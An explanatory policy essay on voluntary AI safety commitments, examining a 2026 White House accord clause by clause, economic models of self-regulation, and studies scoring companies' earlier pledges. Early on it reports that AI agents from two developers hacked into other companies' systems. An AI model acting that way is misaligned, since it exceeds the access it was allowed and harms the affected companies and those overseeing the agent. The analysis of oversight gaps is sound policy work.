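# Can voluntary AI safety frameworks work without thresholds or named accountable officers?

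## What does a voluntary AI safety framework promise, and what can it leave out?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, have made many public promises about safety, such as to test models for dangerous abilities, to let outsiders examine their work, and to share warnings with each other and with governments. No US federal statute requires them to do so, although several states have begun to pass their own laws. Some of the promises are in joint statements that companies sign at a government's invitation, and others are in documents that a single company writes about its own conduct.

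The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Five of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips that many such models run on. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must act and names no one responsible for making sure that it does. People disagree about whether a promise with those two gaps can change what a company does.

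A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Meta made one when it signed the accord. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, is one example. A framework usually contains many voluntary commitments, but a company can also make a commitment without writing a framework, for instance in one sentence at a press conference.

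A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, stated in advance, at which a company must take a stated action. "If a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, we will not release it until outside testers have passed its safeguards" contains a threshold. "We will monitor our models for cyber capabilities" does not, because it specifies neither a level of capability nor what the company must do if a model reaches it. A *named accountable officer* is an identified person who must make sure the company keeps a commitment and who answers for any breach. A chief scientist would be one if, under her company's framework, she had to approve every release and explain to the board why any promised test had not taken place.

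A commitment is *enforceable* when someone can show that the company broke it and the breach has a consequence the company cannot waive. A borrower's promise to deliver audited accounts on time is enforceable if the loan falls due at once when they are late. A pledge to take safety seriously meets neither condition.

The *additional effect* of a commitment is the change it caused, beyond what the company would have done anyway. If a developer budgets for an outside audit in spring and signs a pledge in autumn to have one, the pledge has no additional effect. This effect is hard to measure from outside the company. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published in November 2024, cited progress updates from Google and Salesforce on an earlier White House pledge, but could not establish that the companies had done the work only because of the pledge.

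### Joint pledges and company frameworks

A joint pledge tends to be short and general, since competitors have to agree on every word of it. A company's own framework can go into far more detail about tests and safeguards, but the company can also rewrite it alone. The main joint pledges to governments are these:

- July 2023, Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments to President Joe Biden. CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven* lists among them internal and external red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and the sharing of information about risks. By November 2024 the number of signatories had reached sixteen.
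- May 2024, Seoul: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds in it, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.
- September 2026, Washington: six companies signed the White House accord.
- November 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere endorsed a France-led declaration, along with Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and other governments.

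Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was the first of the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

The Seoul pledge connects the two kinds of document, because each company that signed it promised to write a framework. Five of the accord's six companies (all but Nvidia) were among the original Seoul signatories. The accord's signatories may therefore have thresholds in their own frameworks, even though the accord does not hold them to any.

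The November declaration is non-binding too. Global News reported that the signatories agreed in general terms on a common approach to risk management, on the responsibility of everyone in the "AI ecosystem", and on early warnings when serious cyber incidents occur or developers lose control of an AI system. The most concrete item is a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models. The signatories promised only to "work to" develop it. They also stressed that governments need to write legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens if large-scale damage occurs. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore signed two texts within about two months that treat legislation quite differently, since the accord goes no further than saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

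### Six questions to put to any commitment

A reader can test any of these documents with the same short list:

1. What triggers action?
2. What must the company do?
3. By when?
4. Who must do it?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows a breach?

A hypothetical clause that answered all six questions might say that if a model completes a simulated attack on a hospital network without help, the head of security must suspend outside access within 24 hours, a testing firm that the company did not choose must confirm the suspension, and the company forfeits a deposit if it misses the deadline. Few companies would sign that, and it may not be good policy, but an outsider who had the clause and the facts could tell whether the company had kept its word. The first four answers make that judgement possible, the fifth determines who gets the facts, and the sixth gives the company a reason to care about the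 result.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

The accord followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Many more executives attended the White House meeting than signed the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, those who attended without signing included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, two executives of the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Microsoft's absence is notable because it signed both the 2023 pledge and the November 2026 declaration.

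The body of the text consists of four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The first layer is a set of "robust internal controls" to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", so the list is open. The only trigger is that a company is training or deploying a frontier model, and the clause sets no capability level at which monitoring must lead to further action. A company could observe that a model had become able to design a nerve agent, record the fact, release the model anyway and still comply with the monitoring half of this clause.

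The other half of the first layer is firmer. The controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is close to an outcome standard, which prescribes a measurable result. Outsiders can sometimes tell whether that result has been achieved, since a company may well notice if an AI agent breaks into its servers. Nearly everything else in the accord is a process standard, which prescribes procedures and management systems without specifying the result.

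The second layer is an internal team that each company must "empower" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company remedies any issues. "Empower" could describe a team that can halt a release or one that can only write memos. The duty to remedy "any issues" covers the nerve-agent case only if the company counts the result as an issue. The company also decides what "as intended" means, so a control designed to catch one attempted break-in out of ten would meet the standard by catching one out of ten.

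The third layer uses the same phrase to define the auditor's job, and requires each company to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An *external audit* is an examination by someone outside the company of whether it does what it says. Here the auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended, which is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe. The National Law Review noted that the clause omits the auditor's qualifications, a standard of independence, testing methods, and any duty to report to the public. The company may hire and pay its own auditor and be the only source of information about the result. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) made a similar point about who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. The clause also doesn't specify how often assessments must happen, so one in five years would satisfy it as well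 as one for every new model.

In the fourth layer, each company designates "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. This is the accord's best provision for oversight, because bad news can reach the board without going through managers who may want to release a product quickly. The National Law Review considered it potentially significant for that reason, but noted that nothing prescribes how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee could respond to a damning report just by requesting another in six months and still comply with the accord's text.

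The answers to the third and sixth questions are the same in all four layers. The text has no dates and attaches no consequence to a breach. It provides for no penalty, supervising agency or government certificate. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that he also said he would name someone to oversee it and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials, including Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force's tasks as coordinating federal policy, consulting companies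 and the public, and writing a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. These tasks do not include checking whether the six companies keep the accord.

### Why a team or a committee is not a named person

The accord partly answers the fourth question, who must do it, by giving duties to a team and a board committee. Neither is a named accountable officer. A team's members change and divide the work among themselves, so when a control fails, each may be able to say truthfully that somebody else had that task. A board committee decides by vote, so if it does nothing, the failure belongs as much to the directors who pressed for a remedy as to those who blocked it.

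Executives did sign the accord by name: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The signatures show who made the promise, but nothing in the four layers requires the signers to see it through or sets a consequence for them if their company fails. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. If an auditor found in 2027 that OpenAI's controls had not worked, the accord would not show whether Brockman, Altman, the leader of the internal team or the chair of the board committee had to answer for it.

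### "Believe", "should" and "will"

The force of a commitment also depends on its verbs. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories first state a belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They could violate this statement only by not holding the belief, which no auditor can check. "Should" expresses a standard of good conduct, but people who sincerely say they should exercise more break no promise if they don't. "Will" and "commit to" announce a future act. A signatory who doesn't follow through has broken their word, and others can tell if the act is definite enough to recognise.

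Each of the accord's four layers begins with a bare verb (implement, empower, partner, designate), and commentators have paraphrased them with different degrees of obligation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that companies "must" do these things, the National Law Review that they "should", and AP that they "would". The end of the accord is clearer. There the signatories state that they believe the controls and audits are critical, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. That is a promise, and it is fair to hold the six companies to it. The accord's greater weakness is its undefined terms. Even if it said that companies "will" implement "robust internal controls", each company would still decide what counts as robust.

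### The case for a loose text

One defence of some of this looseness is that developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and the models change quickly. The National Law Review argued that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule that prescribes each technical safeguard. Cato's analysts liked that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and they expected outside scrutiny of procedures to reveal faults before anyone is harmed. They also thought that a public record of good practice would later help courts tell recklessness from accident, and that a public promise might give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to act against a company that broke it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with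 the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

The administration's reasons for a voluntary approach are partly a matter of principle. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg gave a more practical reason, telling reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

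Critics doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing just after the hacking disclosures, and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improve. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents of the November declaration but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up.

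An auditor of technology companies also criticized the accord, arguing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that it needs rules for auditors. Without a credible market for audits, careless auditors can undercut careful ones, and a company that wants a clean report has a strong incentive to pick a cheap, lenient auditor.

Even supporters of the accord had reservations. Cato's analysts asked who would judge whether a control is robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution. They worried that a future frontier developer could decline to join, that smaller companies had no say in rules that might later govern them, and that officials with no defined powers might punish companies arbitrarily. Crowell & Moring warned that the signatories' agreement to meet regularly and set standards together carries legal risk, because plaintiffs have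 already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that already had an internal safety team in August 2026 also changed nothing by promising one in September, and AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

Flexibility is a good reason to leave some of the six questions open, but a poor reason to leave the others open. A capability level that six competitors wrote into a joint text in 2026 might well be wrong by 2027, and so might a fixed list of tests. Rapid technical change can therefore excuse an open trigger and a loosely described duty, but it does little to explain why a text has no dates, no responsible individual and no consequence. A deadline for hiring an auditor does not go out of date because models improve, and neither does the name of the person responsible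 for hiring one.

### What the December dates changed

Some supporters of a short text replied that the details would follow. On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, administration officials met company representatives to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX, which xAI is now part of, attended in xAI's place. The White House then published a statement with the first dates, which Reuters reported in a dispatch carried by CNA (2026). *EUA* (2026), an account of the same statement in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds several details.

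| Layer of the accord | Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team; external auditor | Form the team and hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
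| Board committee | Hold a meeting to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

The third question now has an answer for part of each layer. Some of the wording is also more definite. In September the companies were to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and in December they agreed to "hire" an auditor, which requires a contract and happens on a specific date. The board committee's task is clearer too. In September it was to receive reports and see to repairs, and in December it was also asked to review whether the company complies with the accord as a whole. But this step has the weakest verb. Companies only aim to hold the committee meeting by 31 January, so a company that misses the date can say that it aimed to hold the meeting.

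The technical controls, the part of the accord that would stop a model from breaking into someone's servers, still have no date. The companies only have to announce by 31 December when they will have them. The auditors are due a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they might audit against, and a board committee that meets in January may be reviewing compliance with standards its company has only just adopted or not yet finished. Those standards are "internal", and the reported parts of the statement do not specify who decides what the minimum is. According to Folha de Pernambuco, the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing their internal safety mechanisms. That amounts to an admission that the third layer has no standards to audit against, and it leaves the companies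 under audit largely in charge of writing them.

Three of the original gaps are unchanged since September. None of the announced steps includes a threshold, so a company could meet all four dates without deciding how much danger it would accept from a model. The steps also don't name a responsible individual, and there is no penalty for missing a date.

Even so, the dates make it possible to see whether a company has failed to hire an external auditor. From 1 January 2027, a journalist, a customer or a senator can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired one and who that is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Before December, a company could always reply that it was working on it, and nobody could have called that a breach. Enforcing a commitment requires a way to establish a breach and a consequence that the company cannot waive. The first is now largely in place for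 the hiring of an auditor, but the second would have to come from outside the accord. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days, counted from its announcement, run out on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines. The officials could use their report to record which companies had met the deadlines, though nothing in the published description of their task obliges them to.

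## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

A company can have good reasons to keep a promise that no court or regulator will enforce. Customers may leave if it breaks its word, engineers may resign, and the promised work may partly pay for itself. A simple rule puts these reasons together. A company that considers only its own interests keeps a costly promise when

C < p × (L + S) + B

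- C is the cost of keeping the promise, including any delay to a product.
- p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach and recognise it as one.
- L is what the company then loses in trust, staff or customers.
- S is any formal sanction, such as a fine or a forfeited deposit.
- B is the private benefit of keeping the promise.

Suppose a developer has promised to let outsiders test each model before release. The tests cost 100, in any unit of money, and are worth 20 to the developer because they catch some faults. If the developer is caught skipping them, it loses 300 in business but faces no sanction. Running the tests is therefore worth 300p + 20, where p is the probability of being caught. If p is 0.1, that comes to 50, which is less than the tests cost, so the developer skips them. If p is 0.6, it comes to 200, and the developer runs them. The developer breaks even when p is about 0.27.

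S is zero if there is no sanction, and a missing threshold lowers p, because somebody has to notice what the company did and others then have to agree that it broke the promise. Suppose outsiders have a 0.5 chance of noticing skipped tests, but the promise is so vague that they would call only one case in five a breach. Then p is 0.1. An auditor who noticed every skipped test would raise p only to 0.2, so the right side would be 80 and the developer would still skip them. p can reach 0.6 only if the wording improves as well.

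The rule treats a company as one person, so it doesn't show why the lack of a named officer matters. The company may lose 300 when the breach becomes public, but the manager who skipped the tests may already have collected a bonus for launching on time. If one identified person has to answer for the breach, part of the loss falls on someone who could have prevented it.

A sanction must be very large to make up for a low chance of exposure. If the chance of exposure (p) were 0.6, the hypothetical developer would run the tests without any sanction, but at 0.1 the sanction would have to be more than 500.

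The cost of keeping a promise, C, also changes over time. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay might raise C from 100 to 400. Even if exposure were certain, the right side would be only 320, so the developer would break its promise. A company can therefore keep a promise for years while C is low, then break it the first time it would delay an important release.

### The threat of a law

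A *background threat* is the prospect that government will impose binding rules if voluntary action fails. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) model its effect on a polluter. A regulator offers the polluter an agreement, and if they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with a fixed probability. The polluter compares the certain cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. If the law would cost it 500 and has a 0.2 chance of passing, the expected cost is 100, so the polluter is willing to spend up to 100 voluntarily.

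A modest threat of regulation can lead a company to cut more pollution voluntarily than the law would cut on average, because the first cuts are usually the cheapest. Suppose that cutting pollution by q units costs 5q², so a law requiring a ten-unit cut would cost the company 500. If the law has a 0.2 chance of passing, it would cut two units on average, at an expected cost of 100. The company would therefore spend up to 100 to avoid the law, which is enough to cut about four and a half units.

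But 100 is an upper limit. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) also covers the government's side of the bargain. A government that wants the best for society accepts any agreement at least as good as what it expects from trying to legislate, minus the effort of passing a law. To avoid that effort and the risk of getting nothing, it might accept less than two units. The agreement falls somewhere between the two sides' limits, depending on who bargains better.

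The reasons so far explain why a company would sign an agreement. The threat of a law gives it a reason to keep the agreement only if a breach makes the law more likely. Suppose getting caught would raise the chance of a law that costs the company 500 units by 0.2. That adds 100 units to the company's expected loss if it is caught, but only 10 to the expected loss from a breach if the chance of being caught, p, is 0.1. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, examined a more complicated case, in which the polluter can lobby the legislature and the agreement isn't legally binding. The agreement then never produces the level of pollution control that would be best for society.

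There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that no rule yet restricted fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) compared states and found lower releases where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join such groups. The measure is still imperfect, because conservation groups can also damage a company's reputation without legislation. Companies also had to disclose their toxic releases publicly from 1987, which made poor performance easier to notice.

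Power plants are a second case. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the owners of 46 plants over emission limits for older plants that had undergone major changes. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, estimated how likely each plant was to face a lawsuit. Just before the suits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose estimated likelihood was one standard deviation higher. The threat was enforcement of an existing law, which is more credible than a bill that may never pass.

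### When a government disavows regulation

If a government convinces companies that it is unlikely to regulate, the most they will spend to avoid regulation falls in proportion to the chance they see of it. If the chance of a law that would cost a company 500 units drops from 0.2 to 0.02, the most the company will spend to avoid it drops from 100 units to 10. The administration that sponsored the White House accord has come close to saying it won't regulate, since the vice president praised it for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

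Observers disagree about how credible the threat of government regulation still is. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that companies in other self-regulating industries act largely because they fear disaster and know that government might step in. In his view, the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI, whoever is president. By contrast, a City Journal essay that favours self-regulation called the momentum for new regulation probably unstoppable. Both could be right about different periods. A company that plans several years ahead has to consider the next administration and the next Congress, and state legislatures are already passing laws. The threat of federal action behind the accord looks weak for now, but a company would be unwise to rule it out.

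A government's invitation to sign a voluntary agreement is also poor evidence of a regulatory threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models agreements in which government offers publicity and modest technical help to companies that meet its goals. It suggests that such agreements may be weak tools for governments that face too much opposition to impose a tax, whereas earlier work had treated them as a cheap way to head off clumsy regulation.

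Another difficulty with applying the threat model to AI is that it depends on companies preferring to avoid legislation, but Victor noted that the heads of most big AI companies were calling for regulation. A developer that wants to slow down, but fears that its rivals won't, might welcome a rule that binds everyone. The threat of legislation would give that developer little reason to keep a voluntary promise in the meantime.

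### Free riding

A company *free rides* when it enjoys the reputation or protection that a joint commitment brings without contributing its share. Threatening a whole industry with a law encourages this, because if enough companies act to prevent the law, the others escape it too.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates the problem with two identical firms that emit ten units of pollution each. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax if the firms don't do this voluntarily. Each firm cuts two units if both take part, but a firm that takes part alone has to cut four. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

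| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 earns 100 by staying out and 96 by joining, so it does better to stay out. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 earns 84 by cutting all four units itself and 64 under the tax, so it does better to make the cuts. One firm therefore makes all the cuts and the other makes none. The industry still meets its target and both firms earn more than they would under the tax, but the clean-up costs more in total than if they had shared it. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, so it may decide not to act, and the voluntary approach can collapse.

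AI safety is a harder case than pollution. One firm's extra pollution cuts can make up for another's inaction, because the regulator cares only about the total, but extra testing at Anthropic does nothing to stop an untested xAI model from breaking into a hospital's network. If a single serious incident would lead to a law covering every developer, a careful developer can do everything it promised, at its own expense, and still fail to prevent the law, which gives it less reason to keep the promise.

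### Why weak performers like to sign

A company can also free ride by signing the agreement, enjoying the goodwill and skipping the work. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied this danger in Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

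King and Lenox described how a common code can act as a smoke screen. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once they all adopt the same code, they look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent, which is most useful to the companies most likely to have an accident.

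The invented developer's figures show when a pledge attracts the wrong companies. Suppose no company would run the tests without a pledge. At a p of 0.1, a company that signs and plans to cheat has an expected loss of 30. One that signs and plans to comply has a net cost of 80, after subtracting what the tests are worth to it. If signing brings 50 in goodwill, only the company that plans to cheat gains by signing. At a p of 0.6, that company's expected loss rises to 180, so if signing brings 100 in goodwill, only the company that plans to comply gains. Better detection therefore improves both which companies sign and how they behave afterward.

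All six signatories of the White House accord made the same promises, so customers cannot tell them apart by their signatures alone.

### Signing to forestall a law, or to write it

Companies have long said openly that they want to stay ahead of legislators. Maxwell and colleagues quote Herbert Phillips, technical director of the home appliance makers' association, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". They also cite six large Wall Street firms that tightened their controls on derivatives trading in 1995 to try to prevent legal restrictions.

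In Maxwell and colleagues' model, consumers have to spend time and money organising before they can lobby for stricter rules, so companies can clean up just enough to make lobbying not worth the trouble. Under certain conditions, this leaves both sides better off than a political fight would, because consumers forgo lobbying only when what they already have is at least as good as what they could expect to win. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favoured letting competitors coordinate their voluntary efforts, an idea that bears on the antitrust worries about the White House accord.

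In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company that acts on its own before the government proposes a voluntary agreement leaves society worse off than if it had waited. The early action leaves the government with less to gain from a law, so officials put less effort into getting one passed. The weaker threat of a law then leads to a weaker agreement. If the government could only legislate, the same early action would benefit society. Whether an early pledge benefits society therefore depends partly on what officials would otherwise have done.

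A company that expects a law may keep a promise in order to shape that law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the aluminium producer Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level and then testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. The head of its energy division stressed that a law handing out emission permits should account for past progress. Such a law would have rewarded Alcoa for cuts it had already made.

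Some critics see the same strategy in the White House accord's suggestion that it could later become law. If Congress codified the four layers, the six signatories would already have the teams, auditors and committees, while a smaller rival would have to start from nothing. This motive raises B, which makes a company more likely to keep its word. But it also gives the company a reason to choose promises that are cheap for itself and expensive for newcomers, and those promises may have little to do with the worst risks.

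### A race between developers who can promise to be careful

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two AI developers racing over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a careful developer pays for safety precautions. A careless one skips them and moves faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains.

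Two careless developers win prizes 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so they do better on average if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which means a risk below one third. But carelessness also spreads at higher risks, up to about 78%, because a careless developer that races a careful one takes the whole prize. At risks between one third and about 78%, both developers would gain if both were careful, yet developers who copy whoever is winning become careless. If a careless developer is v times as fast as a careful one, this dilemma covers risks from 1 − 1/v to 1 − 1/(3v).

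Han and colleagues then let two developers promise each other, before the race, to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. When the other developer does the punishing, it also loses some speed. A developer that never promised faces no penalty for being careless. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread among 100 developers that tend to imitate the most successful.

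In the model, most developers at low risk decline to promise and race openly. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy is to promise, keep the promise if the partner has also made it, and punish partners who break it. At higher risks, most developers are careful without any promise. Letting developers promise also works better than penalising all carelessness, which suppresses risk-taking even where it is beneficial in the model. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that promise and then cheat survive.

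The paper's good results depend on a sanction for developers who sign and then cheat. The White House accord has none, so the paper supports it less than the title might suggest. The model also makes assumptions that favor commitments. It assumes that a developer always knows whether its rival kept the promise, and that every action is clearly safe or unsafe, so nobody disputes what counts as a breach. Each race has only two developers, although Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more. They did not test any of this against data from real companies.

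The model's treatment of disaster is harder to accept. In the model, a disaster means that the careless developer loses its winnings and nobody else is hurt. A risk of nearly one third can therefore count as worth taking, but that calculation excludes everyone who would suffer from an AI-enabled attack. Counting them would shrink the range in which society should want developers to race freely.

### Mission, staff and the fear of a shared disaster

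Many people in AI companies would find this view too cynical. They joined to make a dangerous technology safer, their colleagues would protest a broken promise, and a catastrophe would ruin the whole industry. For these reasons, a developer could behave well even without the threat of sanctions.

Fear of a shared disaster has the best historical support. The whole chemical industry suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most of the public did not distinguish between companies. This fear helped produce Responsible Care, just as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led nuclear companies to start inspecting each other.

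Yet a shared loss is a weak reason for any one company to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost each of six companies 100. A company deciding how much to spend on prevention counts its own 100 and ignores the 500 that the others would lose. But fear of an accident does give each company a strong interest in making the other five careful, and so in paying for joint inspections. Victor, who sits on the advisory board of the nuclear industry's inspection body, doubted that any AI incident up to September 2026 had been frightening enough to produce a serious inspection system of that kind.

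A sincere mission raises B, since a company that cares about safety values the tests for more than the faults they catch. If B is greater than C, the company keeps its promise even when nobody is watching. But it would have run the tests anyway, so the promise had no additional effect. A promise can still strengthen the mission. King and Lenox review the argument that a common code can change what managers consider normal, spread good practice and embarrass laggards in front of their peers. They concluded from their own study of Responsible Care that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance.

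Employees are probably the strongest informal force in AI, because they see what happens inside the company, which raises p, and skilled researchers are hard to replace, which raises L. But they may also own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed, which gives them a reason to oppose a delay. They can also only hold a company to what it promised, and an employee who believes that a new model is too dangerous to release can't point to any line in the accord that the release would break.

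## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

The first deadlines under the White House accord fall on 31 December 2026, so nobody can yet check whether its signatories met them. The promises companies made to President Biden in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024 are old enough to check. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own published documents, so it is easier to see whether a company wrote something down than whether it behaved more safely.

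### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. All made essentially the same eight commitments. The White House had not defined what counted as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 short excerpts, such as the promise to set up an insider threat detection programme. A company earned one point for each excerpt its public documents showed it had satisfied.

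The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and the rules of programs that pay outsiders to find flaws, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and excerpt. They agreed on 75.6% of them, compared with the roughly half expected if both had guessed at random. The whole team settled the rest and named ambiguous wording in the commitments as a core source of the disagreement.

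The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points (13.3%).

| Commitment | Points available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
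| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models inside and outside the company | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |

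Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Protecting them has the lowest average score in the study, whether that average is the 17% in the summary or the 22.9% in the results section. The two figures differ only because of Palantir, which is listed among eleven companies with no points in the summary but has all three points in the detailed scores.

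### What the 53% measures

The average of 53% is the share of checklist items for which companies had published adequate evidence, so it doesn't measure how often they kept their promises.

The true rate of compliance could be higher, because a company that did the work but published nothing about it could still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it catches disloyal employees.

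Compliance could also be lower. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received the points for labelling such content, and without them the average for that commitment falls from 92% to 84%. All sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum just by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The overall average also drops to 49% if each of the eight commitments counts equally, regardless of its number of excerpts.

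Some companies could object that the pledge didn't cover their models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of December 2024 without deciding whether the pledge covered it.

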